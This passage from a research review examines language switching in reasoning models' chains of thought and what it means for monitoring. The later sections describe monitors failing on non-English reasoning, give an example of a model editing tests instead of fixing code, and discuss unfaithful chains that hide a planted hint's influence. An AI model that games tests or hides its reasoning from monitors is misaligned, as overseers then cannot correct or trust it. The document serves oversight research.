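All three models are distilled. The full R1 solved about 93% of the Hindi puzzles with no restriction, so it had little room to improve. The results are a good reason to let a smaller model reason in English on Hindi questions, but they may not apply to stronger models.

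### Keeping Chinese reasoning in Chinese

Li and colleagues ran the reverse test on QwQ-32B-Preview, blocking English words but not mathematical notation while the model reasoned about Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 91%, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017).

On 118 questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, however, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. The researchers suggest that it had been trained on such questions mostly in Chinese but habitually switched to English, in which it was weaker at answering them.

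They then tested individual switches by blocking the change of language and comparing the final answer with the original one. They also forced some switches where the model was nearly undecided between the two languages. They counted a switch as helpful if only the version with the switch reached the right answer, harmful if only the version without it did, and neutral otherwise. Of about 12,000 switches on MATH500, 85% were neutral, 11% helpful and 4% harmful. On the examination questions, 76% were neutral, 14% helpful and 10% harmful.

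Most switches therefore had no effect on whether the answer was correct. Some of the remaining 15% on MATH500 may have little to do with language, because any edit can change the course of a long chain of reasoning. A control that replaced a word with a synonym in the same language would show how often this happens. If the model were right half the time, chance alone should produce about as many harmful changes as helpful ones. But it was right about 91% of the time on MATH500, so the expected ratio is hard to guess.

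Li and colleagues next trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict whether a switch would help. Its inputs are the model's hidden states at five layers, the direction of the switch, whether the model switched on its own, and how uncertain the model was between the languages. During generation, the probe blocks switches it predicts will be harmful and forces those it predicts will help.

Averaged over five random splits, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and by 2.92 points on the examination questions. Each examination test set had only about 24 questions, so one more correct answer would add about four points. The researchers also scored the probe's decisions against the labels, adding a point for each useful intervention and subtracting one for each damaging one. The average score on the examination questions was almost exactly zero, so it is doubtful that better choices of language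 caused the gain there. The MATH500 result is more convincing because the average score was positive, but the gain is still only one or two problems in each test set of about 100.

### Why the two studies need not conflict

Li and colleagues found that restricting a model to one language made it worse at mathematics. The restriction kept the model from using English on problems where English apparently helped. Wang and colleagues found that models did better at logic puzzles when restricted to Latin script, which forced them out of languages in which they were weak. Both results fit the view that accuracy depends on whether the model can use the language in which it does that kind of task best.

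The same view explains the results on the examination questions, where Chinese was the stronger language. It also fits the results on the Chinese puzzles, where using only the Latin script lowered accuracy from 66% to 56%. Using only Chinese characters lowered it by just one point, perhaps because knights-and-knaves puzzles need fewer English technical terms than university-style mathematics. The models also differed, and QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages unusually often.

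In a broader check, Lin and Jurgens analysed 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them, in seven languages including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. After adjusting for differences such as question difficulty, they found that responses with reasoning mostly in English had 1.9 times the odds of being correct compared with those with reasoning mostly in the language of the prompt. This would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 66%.

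Among responses that mixed languages, those with accurate wording and a more even mixture tended to be correct more often, while those that switched frequently tended to be wrong more often. More fluent responses were not correct more often. These are correlations, and some differed between analyses. In an earlier analysis of 17 models, the frequency of switching was not significantly correlated with correctness. Irregular switching was correlated with wrong answers in that analysis, but very slightly with correct answers in the larger one. The advantage of English is the best supported of these findings, and it agrees with the script experiment.

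### Four explanations for switching

The training data best explain which languages appear. Models switch mainly to English and Chinese, the languages that dominate their training text. Lin and Jurgens found that models often reasoned mostly in Chinese when prompted in Arabic, Hindi or Thai. None of these three languages is related to Chinese or shares its script, so models don't simply choose the language closest to the prompt's. But the training data alone can't explain why the same base model switches more after reinforcement learning.

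In a variant of this explanation, Xiao suggested that o1 switched to Chinese because OpenAI and others used Chinese companies to label data. Slashdot lists this among several theories. It would not explain the switches to Persian, and nobody outside OpenAI could test it.

Token economy is a weaker explanation. It may explain the choice of a particular word, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" takes one token in QwQ's vocabulary, while its Chinese equivalents take two. But R1-Zero's reward contained no bonus for brevity, and its responses grew longer in training. If models switched to save tokens, they should also often switch from English to Chinese, which can be more compact, yet they almost never did so on MATH500. Reasoning in response to Chinese prompts wasn't reliably shorter either. QwQ-32B-Preview used 39% fewer tokens on Chinese prompts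 than on English ones for the entrance examination questions, but 65% more for problems from the AIME competition.

Some switches are useful, as shown by the 5.6-point loss on MATH500 when switching was prevented. The rise in mixing with difficulty is more ambiguous. A model could switch on hard problems because switching helps, or because it is stuck and its writing has become less controlled. Li and colleagues saw complete changes to English on hard problems, often ending in failure, which fits the second explanation better. So do the repetitive loops that Apollo observed in GPT-5.3-Codex.

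The last explanation is that nothing in training discourages switching. When the reward is for correct answers, two chains that reach the same result earn the same reward, so the language can drift. TechSpot quotes Matthew Guzdial, a University of Alberta researcher, as saying that a model doesn't know that languages are different and that it is "all just text" to it. The large majority of switches are neutral, which fits this explanation well.

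These explanations are compatible. The training data supply the languages, rewards can reinforce switches that come with correct answers, and switches that neither help nor hurt survive because nothing penalizes them. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about whether reasoning will drift away from ordinary English unless developers intervene. Some expect that it will. Others point out that most companies' models write readable reasoning, and they regard the strangest examples, from OpenAI's o3, as a product of poor training. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because a model with readable reasoning may have had training that specifically encouraged it.

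### DeepSeek's reward for consistent language

DeepSeek did intervene. To train R1, it first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then added a *language consistency reward* to the reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* describes adding this number directly to the rest of the reward. Suppose a correct answer and the right format are worth one point each. A correct chain with 5% foreign words then scores 2.95, compared with 3 for a correct chain without any and 2 for a wrong chain without any.

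The effect of that 0.05 depends on the other attempts at the same question. If all 16 attempts are correct and half of them contain 5% foreign words, the average reward is 2.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025. The consistent chains get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones -1, as large as if the mixed ones had been wrong. If half of the consistent chains and half of the mixed ones are wrong, the advantages are as follows:

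| Chain of thought | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 3.00 | +1.05 |
| Correct, 5% foreign words | 2.95 | +0.95 |
| Wrong, one language | 2.00 | -0.95 |
| Wrong, 5% foreign words | 1.95 | -1.05 |

Correctness now counts about 20 times as much as language in the reward. Mixing is therefore discouraged most strongly on questions the model always gets right, and only weakly on those where switching languages might affect whether the answer is correct. This may be one reason discouraging mixing lowers performance so little.

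DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores comparable and made coding scores slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people prefer text they can read.

Both sides of the debate about switching cite this result. Li and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that mixing helps, but the loss was slight and appeared only in coding. The result is at least as good evidence that a model can learn to do without most of its switching. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% to 77.9%) but lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% to 88.1%). Comparing these released models can't settle the matter, because R1 also had extra fine-tuning, general training data and a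 second round of reinforcement learning, any of which could explain the differences.

How well the reward works also depends on the choice of target language. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the model may reason and even answer in English when the question is in any other language.

### Making a model reason in the user's language

Developers can also choose the language without retraining. According to Lin and Jurgens, Yong and colleagues did so by giving instructions in the prompt and by writing the first words of the reasoning in the target language for the model to continue. Liu and colleagues also supplied the first words in their study of 11 languages. Restricting the script is stricter, because the model can't return later to the script it would otherwise use.

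Fine-tuning on examples is a less reliable way to control language switching than it sounds. Lin and Jurgens trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on up to a million tokens per language. They tried reasoning translated into the language of the prompt, English reasoning and mixed reasoning, and all three produced almost no significant change in how the models switched languages.

Training the models to translate ordinary sentences into English had the broadest effect, even though these examples contained no reasoning. The models then reasoned in English more often and mixed languages more accurately. Accuracy on reasoning questions rose by 2.26 points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. The effect was 4.20 points more favourable in these languages than in Hindi, Indonesian and Malay, which suggests that accuracy fell slightly in those three. For Yoruba speakers, the training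 improved the answers but made the reasoning less likely to be in Yoruba, so a developer who wants readable reasoning would train such a model differently from one who wants correct answers.

### Different wording or different reasoning

A language requirement can change a model's answer as well as the wording of its reasoning. The model reads its own reasoning as it continues, so a different word can lead to different later steps. This sometimes happens, since the restrictions on decoding changed the final answers.

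They may also overstate the effect. A mask can block an English term in the middle of a sentence and force the model to continue with a word it would rarely have chosen. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may lower performance. With training, a model can learn other ways to express the same step, which could explain why DeepSeek's reward left mathematics scores almost unchanged while the mask lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 5.6 points.

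Hidden states offer some evidence about the processing behind a model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to R1-70B on Hindi puzzles and recorded the script of the top token at each layer. Latin script dominated until the final layers, where the Hindi script appeared. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in the hidden states and in the written reasoning. Correlations between the hidden states and the written reasoning ranged from 0.72 to 0.996 across three models and two languages.

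The researchers conclude that switching reflects the model's internal preferences. But each correlation is calculated from only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will correlate strongly. Some of the agreement between the hidden states and the written language may also be unavoidable, because a hidden state that produces an English word must decode to Latin script by the last layer. To show that the hidden states cause the switch, researchers would have to change them and see whether the written language changes too.

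The readouts suggest that a model can write Hindi while its middle layers still decode to English, much as Llama-2's did when it produced Chinese words. Requiring the model to write in Hindi may therefore change only what the last layers do at each step, until the model reads the Hindi text back and continues from it.

A more direct test would separate finding a solution from writing it down. Researchers could let a model reason in any language, translate the finished chain into the user's language, and have the model answer from the translation. They would compare these answers with the model's answers from the original chain and from reasoning written in the user's language from the start. If the translated chain worked as well as the original but reasoning in the user's language did worse, the language would matter for finding the solution but not for recording it. A developer could then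 let the model reason in whichever language suited the problem and give the user a translation.

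## Monitoring written reasoning that is not in English

A translation would also let an English-only monitor read the reasoning, but reading is only part of a monitor's job. Suppose a user asks a model in Thai to repair a program, and the model instead edits the tests that check it. A monitor of the Thai reasoning can fail in three ways:

- The monitor can't read Thai. The reasoning says plainly that the model changed the tests, and no alarm goes off.
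- The monitor reads Thai but judges it worse than English. It takes the edit for routine maintenance, although it would have flagged the same sentence in English.
- The reasoning is less faithful in Thai. It describes a repair and never mentions the tests, so even a native speaker would miss what happened.

Translating Thai reasoning reliably helps only a monitor that can't read Thai. It improves the monitor's judgement only if the translator handles Thai better than the monitor does, and it can't restore a step that the model never wrote down.

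*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* separates unreadable reasoning from incomplete reasoning by grading legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. In one example, a model is asked in English for the hypotenuse of a right triangle and reasons in German. The reasoning scores 0 for legibility because its language differs from that of the question, and 4 for coverage because every step is there. The rule is deliberately strict. It assumes the reader is the person who asked the question and has no translator, and it treats an unexpected switch of language as an anomaly that a monitor should flag. The researchers concede that the rule may not suit translation tasks, or models that habitually reason in one dominant language.

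On difficult benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 got 99.2% of the available marks for legibility, although it occasionally switched to Chinese. No chain of thought from any of the five models tested scored below 2, so none was entirely in another language. But Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned these scores, and they depend on the grader. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading, Qwen3 235B's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%.

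### Two general evaluations

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model. In the Thai example, the inability to read and the poor judgement are faults of the monitor, while the missing step is a fault of the model's reasoning.

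OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In some, researchers change something in the model's environment, and the monitor must find out why the behaviour changed. Others use problems with few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in its reward.

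In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and outputs. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and more capable models were generally better monitors. OpenAI sorts its evaluations into neutral tasks, sycophancy, bias and misalignment, but not by language, so a good overall result is little evidence of how well a monitor can read Thai.

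OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* asks whether models can change their reasoning on request. A model that can't do so when asked may also be unable to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Telling models they were being monitored raised compliance slightly, while longer reasoning lowered it.

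The instructions OpenAI describes concern lower-case letters, forbidden keywords, added words and missing spaces, not the choice of language. Models may control language quite differently from these features. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, told eight models to think in the language of the question. R1-Qwen-32B, one of DeepSeek's distilled models, wrote 87% of its sentences in German for German questions and 70% in Arabic for Arabic questions, but only 5% in French for French questions.

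These percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because they are percentages of sentences instead of whole chains and the question was already in the requested language. They are still a good reason to test control over language separately.

### Judges that agree less in some languages

An automated monitor is a form of *LLM-as-a-judge*, in which one language model assesses another's output. An ideal judge would give the same verdict on the same content in any language. Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on parallel texts in 25 languages. As Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, report, they found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3:

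$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P_e* is the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement in 50% of cases, a kappa of 0.3 means agreement in 65%. Agreement was lower in languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training improved it.

Mehrabi and colleagues collected more than a million scores from four judges in 27 languages, using nine kinds of prompt. Most of the texts were reference answers written by people, so differences in scores should come mainly from the judging. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. The largest fall was 2.16 points, in Yoruba. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score could therefore behave very differently after its instructions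 are translated, even though that change looks harmless.

However, Gemma's gain may have little to do with language, because its scores were unusually low only with the plainest prompt and were in line with the other judges' under every other kind of prompt. In the same study, language explained 32.5% of the variation in translation scores, but only 3.0% once the researchers left out the one dataset of machine translations. The quality of those translations did differ between languages, so lower scores in a language don't by themselves show that a judge is unfair to it.

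The judges also disagreed about which prompts gave the highest scores. For translation, the average correlation between their prompt rankings was 0.46 in languages with plenty of text and 0.04 in those with the least. A developer who picks a prompt because it works for one judge in English has almost no reason to expect it to work for another in Yoruba.

All of this concerns the quality of translations, summaries, answers and mathematical solutions. A monitor of reasoning may have to find one incriminating sentence among thousands of harmless words, and language could affect that task more or less than it affects judgments of quality. There is little direct evidence. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language-processing research and found 33 relevant papers that used language models as judges in multilingual settings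 or for languages with little available text. Only four dealt with safety or toxicity. The survey also found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and usually relied on just one.

### A planted hint in 13 languages

Researchers need to know what caused a model's answer to test whether its written reasoning includes that cause, so they often plant one. In *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and tested 16 models in 13 languages. The correct answer was A, and the hints pointed to C. Simple hints did so directly. Complex hints set A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, and gave the answer as the letter for (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder after dividing K + Q by 4.

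The researchers counted a chain as deceptive if the model chose C and its reasoning hid, distorted or rationalised the hint's influence:

$$\text{deception rate} = \frac{\text{deceptive chains}}{\text{all chains that end in C}}$$

The average deception rate was 95.9%, counting only the questions on which a model chose C. For example, a model that chose C on 200 of 1,000 questions and failed to give the hint as its reason on 192 of those 200 would have a rate of 96%.

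Onyame and colleagues conclude that monitoring is fragile when the language changes, but their results are better evidence that it is fragile in general. For most combinations of model and language, the failure rate (the share of chains that don't honestly report the hint) was close to the maximum, and the four example chains they publish are in English. This suggests that English is not much safer, though they found the strongest failures in languages with little training text. The average of 95.9% doesn't show how large the difference is, since it could come from 95.9% in every language or from 100% in twelve languages and about 47% in the thirteenth. Even a small difference could matter near the maximum, because a rise from 94% to 99% would cut the share of chains that honestly report the hint from 6% to 1%.

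The complex hint also tests whether a model can carry out the procedure. In languages with little text, it pushed more answers to B or D, options the hint did not favour. Some of the effect of language therefore comes from confusion rather than concealment.

#### Whether "deception" is the right word

The deception rate doesn't measure whether a model tries to make someone believe something false, which is what deception normally means. The hint is part of the prompt and reads like an instruction. In one published example, Qwen3-32B solved a chemistry question correctly, then wrote that it should now apply the "answer-encoding instruction". It noted that the prompt didn't define K and Q, arbitrarily chose 1 for each, and got C. Anyone reading the chain could see that the model had used the hint.

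Claude Haiku 4.5's chain is even harder to call deceptive. The model first read K and Q as positions in the alphabet, continuing the hint's numbering. That makes K = 10 and Q = 16, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2, which is C. This is the most natural reading of the hint, and the model followed it openly. It then tried three other readings, dismissed the two that gave a different letter, and presented the result as agreement among the readings. A monitor should probably flag this poor reasoning, but the chain doesn't conceal the hint.

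About 67% of the failures involved this kind of invented procedure. A monitor that only had to predict whether the model used the hint could have been correct in many of these cases. OpenAI lists reliance on a hint among the benign properties that a monitor might try to predict.

A more worrying reasoning chain from GPT-OSS-120B described the hint as a "nonsense hidden instruction" and concluded that the answer was A, but the model's final answer was C. A monitor could catch the contradiction by comparing the reasoning with the answer, but it couldn't determine the cause from the reasoning. "Unfaithfulness", which Onyame and colleagues also use, describes all of these cases better than "deception".

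Some chains that seem unfaithful may not be. Suppose a model chooses C on 10% of questions without a hint and on 12% with one. Most of its C answers with the hint would have been C without it, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be accurate. In a replication on 11 models, Dhoot found that models unfaithfully followed simple hints at well above the baseline rate, but followed complex hints that required computation at close to that rate. This objection applies mainly to chains that don't mention the hint, since a chain that invents values for K and Q uses the hint.

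#### The first 15% of the reasoning

Onyame and colleagues also used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of the four letters as the models wrote. They report that models often committed to C within the first 15% of the text. If so, most of the reasoning would come too late to explain the choice.

"Committed" is too strong for some of the evidence. In GPT-OSS-120B, C was the most likely answer early on after a simple hint, but after a complex one the probability of A sometimes rose first. C could also remain a likely answer in runs that ended in A, so a high early probability didn't determine the final answer. After a simple hint, that early probability may partly reflect the prompt the model has just read, which favours C. A better test would be to cut the reasoning off after 15% and make the model answer at once, as Liu and colleagues did with mathematics problems.

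### Swapping and damaging the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness without a hint, by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. They mainly used school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and made the models reason in the language of the question by supplying the first words of the reasoning.

In the first test, R1-Qwen-14B received reasoning it had written for the same problem in another language. On Chinese questions, its accuracy was 87% with its Chinese reasoning but 40% with its Telugu reasoning. On Telugu questions, its accuracy rose from 38% with Telugu reasoning to 87% with Chinese reasoning. The model could evidently answer Telugu questions when given good reasoning, so its main weakness was producing that reasoning in Telugu.

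They also translated the reasoning into English with Google Translate before swapping it. These are the accuracies when the question itself was in English:

| Language of the reasoning | Original text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 86% |
| Thai | 81% | 82% |
| Japanese | 76% | 73% |
| Bengali | 65% | 64% |
| Telugu | 41% | 37% |
| Swahili | 33% | 35% |

Zhao and colleagues take the Swahili and Telugu results as a sign that models make better use of reasoning in English. But the Swahili gain is small, and the Telugu figure fell. The table is more useful as evidence about translation, which kept nearly everything the model needed to reach the answer but didn't fix weak reasoning. Arithmetic is an easy case, because translation preserves numbers better than it preserves hints of intent.

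In another test, the researchers changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and counted how often the model gave the wrong number as its answer. A model that copies the error is at least using its written reasoning.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 53% |
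| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their written reasoning more in other languages than in English. The results for R1-Qwen-32B fit this well, but R1-Llama-8B copied the error more often in English than in German or Swahili, and R1-Llama-70B copied it least in Chinese. Qwen3-32B almost never copied it, perhaps because it had memorised the problems.

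Low accuracy also makes some languages hard to compare. R1-Llama-8B solved hardly any Swahili problems to begin with, so the same error lowered its accuracy by only three percentage points. Those three points were 73% of its accuracy, so the small drop doesn't show that its answers didn't depend on its reasoning.

Where the pattern holds, it is evidence against the idea that reasoning is less faithful outside English. A likely explanation is that models can do more of the reasoning in their hidden states in English, as Liu and colleagues found, and have to write more of it down in languages they know less well. That could make a chain in Thai more informative than one in English. But an answer can depend on the written steps even if those steps leave out a hint, so this result doesn't contradict what Onyame and colleagues found. A model can also copy the last number without having followed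 the argument before it. Whether reasoning is less faithful in other languages remains open, and the answer may depend on the model and on what a monitor needs to find out.

### How an average hides the difference

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad chains in English and 50% of those in other languages. Its total recall, the share of all bad chains it catches, is the average of the two weighted by how common each kind is. If *w* is the share of bad chains that are not in English,

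$$R = 0.9\,(1 - w) + 0.5\,w$$

| Share of bad chains not in English | Total recall | Share of missed chains not in English |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 88.4% | 17% |
| 30% | 78.0% | 68% |

At 4%, total recall is so close to 90% that a developer could easily overlook the problem. If the share rose to 30%, because the model had new users or switched languages more often, recall would fall by more than ten points even though the monitor hadn't changed.

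The weights are shares of the bad chains, which may differ from shares of all traffic. If 4% of all chains are not in English but these go wrong five times as often as English ones, they make up about 17% of the bad chains, and total recall is 83%. A higher error rate in non-English chains is realistic because some models switch languages more on hard problems or when their reasoning has degraded.

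Reporting recall for each language would reveal the difference, but only with enough examples in each. If measured recall is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 bad chains in Thai and about 7 with 200. Developers who can't collect that many for every language could group languages by how much training text each has, although a group average can also hide differences within the group.

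### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in what they cost and in what they lose:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it loses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language detection | Very little computation | Single foreign words, and similar languages it confuses |
| Translation into English | An extra model pass over the text | Ambiguity, tone and anything the translator gets wrong |
| A multilingual judge | Testing in every language | Consistency between languages |
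| Escalation of unreadable passages | Time from skilled readers | Speed, and languages for which no reader is available |
| Results for each language | Labelled examples in each one | Nothing, but it only reveals the problem |

Language detection reduces the computation the other remedies need. If chains are 10,000 tokens long and 4% are not in English, translating only those adds about 400 tokens per chain on average, instead of 10,000. Zhao and colleagues identified the language of each sentence, but a monitor also needs to check for unexpected scripts to catch a single Chinese word in an English sentence. The detector should send the translator the surrounding text too, since the translator may misread a word without context.

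Translation is the best first step for a monitor that works well in English, but the monitor should keep the original too. It can read both versions and raise an alarm if either looks suspicious. This protects against a translation that softens an incriminating phrase, but causes more false alarms. If each version produces false alarms on 1% of ordinary chains, using both produces them on up to 2%.

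A multilingual judge avoids the translation step and its errors, but the low agreement Fu and Liu found means developers shouldn't assume it works equally well in every language. They should probably put more effort into choosing the judge than into writing its prompt. In Mehrabi and colleagues' study, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompt only 1.2%, although the best prompt depended on the judge. Using several judges would reduce dependence on any one model's weak languages, but it would multiply the running cost.

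Some passages will remain unreadable after translation. The monitor should report these as unread instead of treating the lack of an alarm as a sign of safety. If a system produces a million reasoning chains a day and 4% are not in English, sending 1% of those to a person would mean 400 cases a day. Reviewing that many is feasible for Chinese or Spanish but much harder for Yoruba. The system could hold any action that might do serious harm until someone has read the passage.

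Developers could also make the model reason in a language the monitor handles well, though a user who asked in another language may then be unable to follow the reasoning. Requiring the user's language instead has mixed effects on accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues supplied the first words of R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning in Yoruba, the share of its sentences written in Yoruba rose from 20% to 94%, and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 28% to 25%. In French, the share rose from 5% to 97% and accuracy rose slightly.

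If the reasoning leaves out the real cause, reading it better won't help, and the monitor needs more evidence. OpenAI found that asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint meaningfully, generally made its behaviour easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before replying, not from the reply. A developer could ask such questions in English about reasoning in Thai, though nobody appears to have tested this. Monitors of hidden states may also help, but developers need to check them separately in each language.

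To choose between these remedies, a developer needs to know which failure is responsible. The developer can test the monitor on bad chains written in English, on Thai translations of those chains, and on bad chains that the model wrote in Thai, both before and after translation into English. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the English chains but 60% of their Thai translations. The content is the same, so the loss comes from the monitor or the translation. If the monitor catches only 70% of the Thai-written chains even after translation into English, either the translator lost the evidence or the model never wrote it down. A Thai speaker can find out which by reading the originals.
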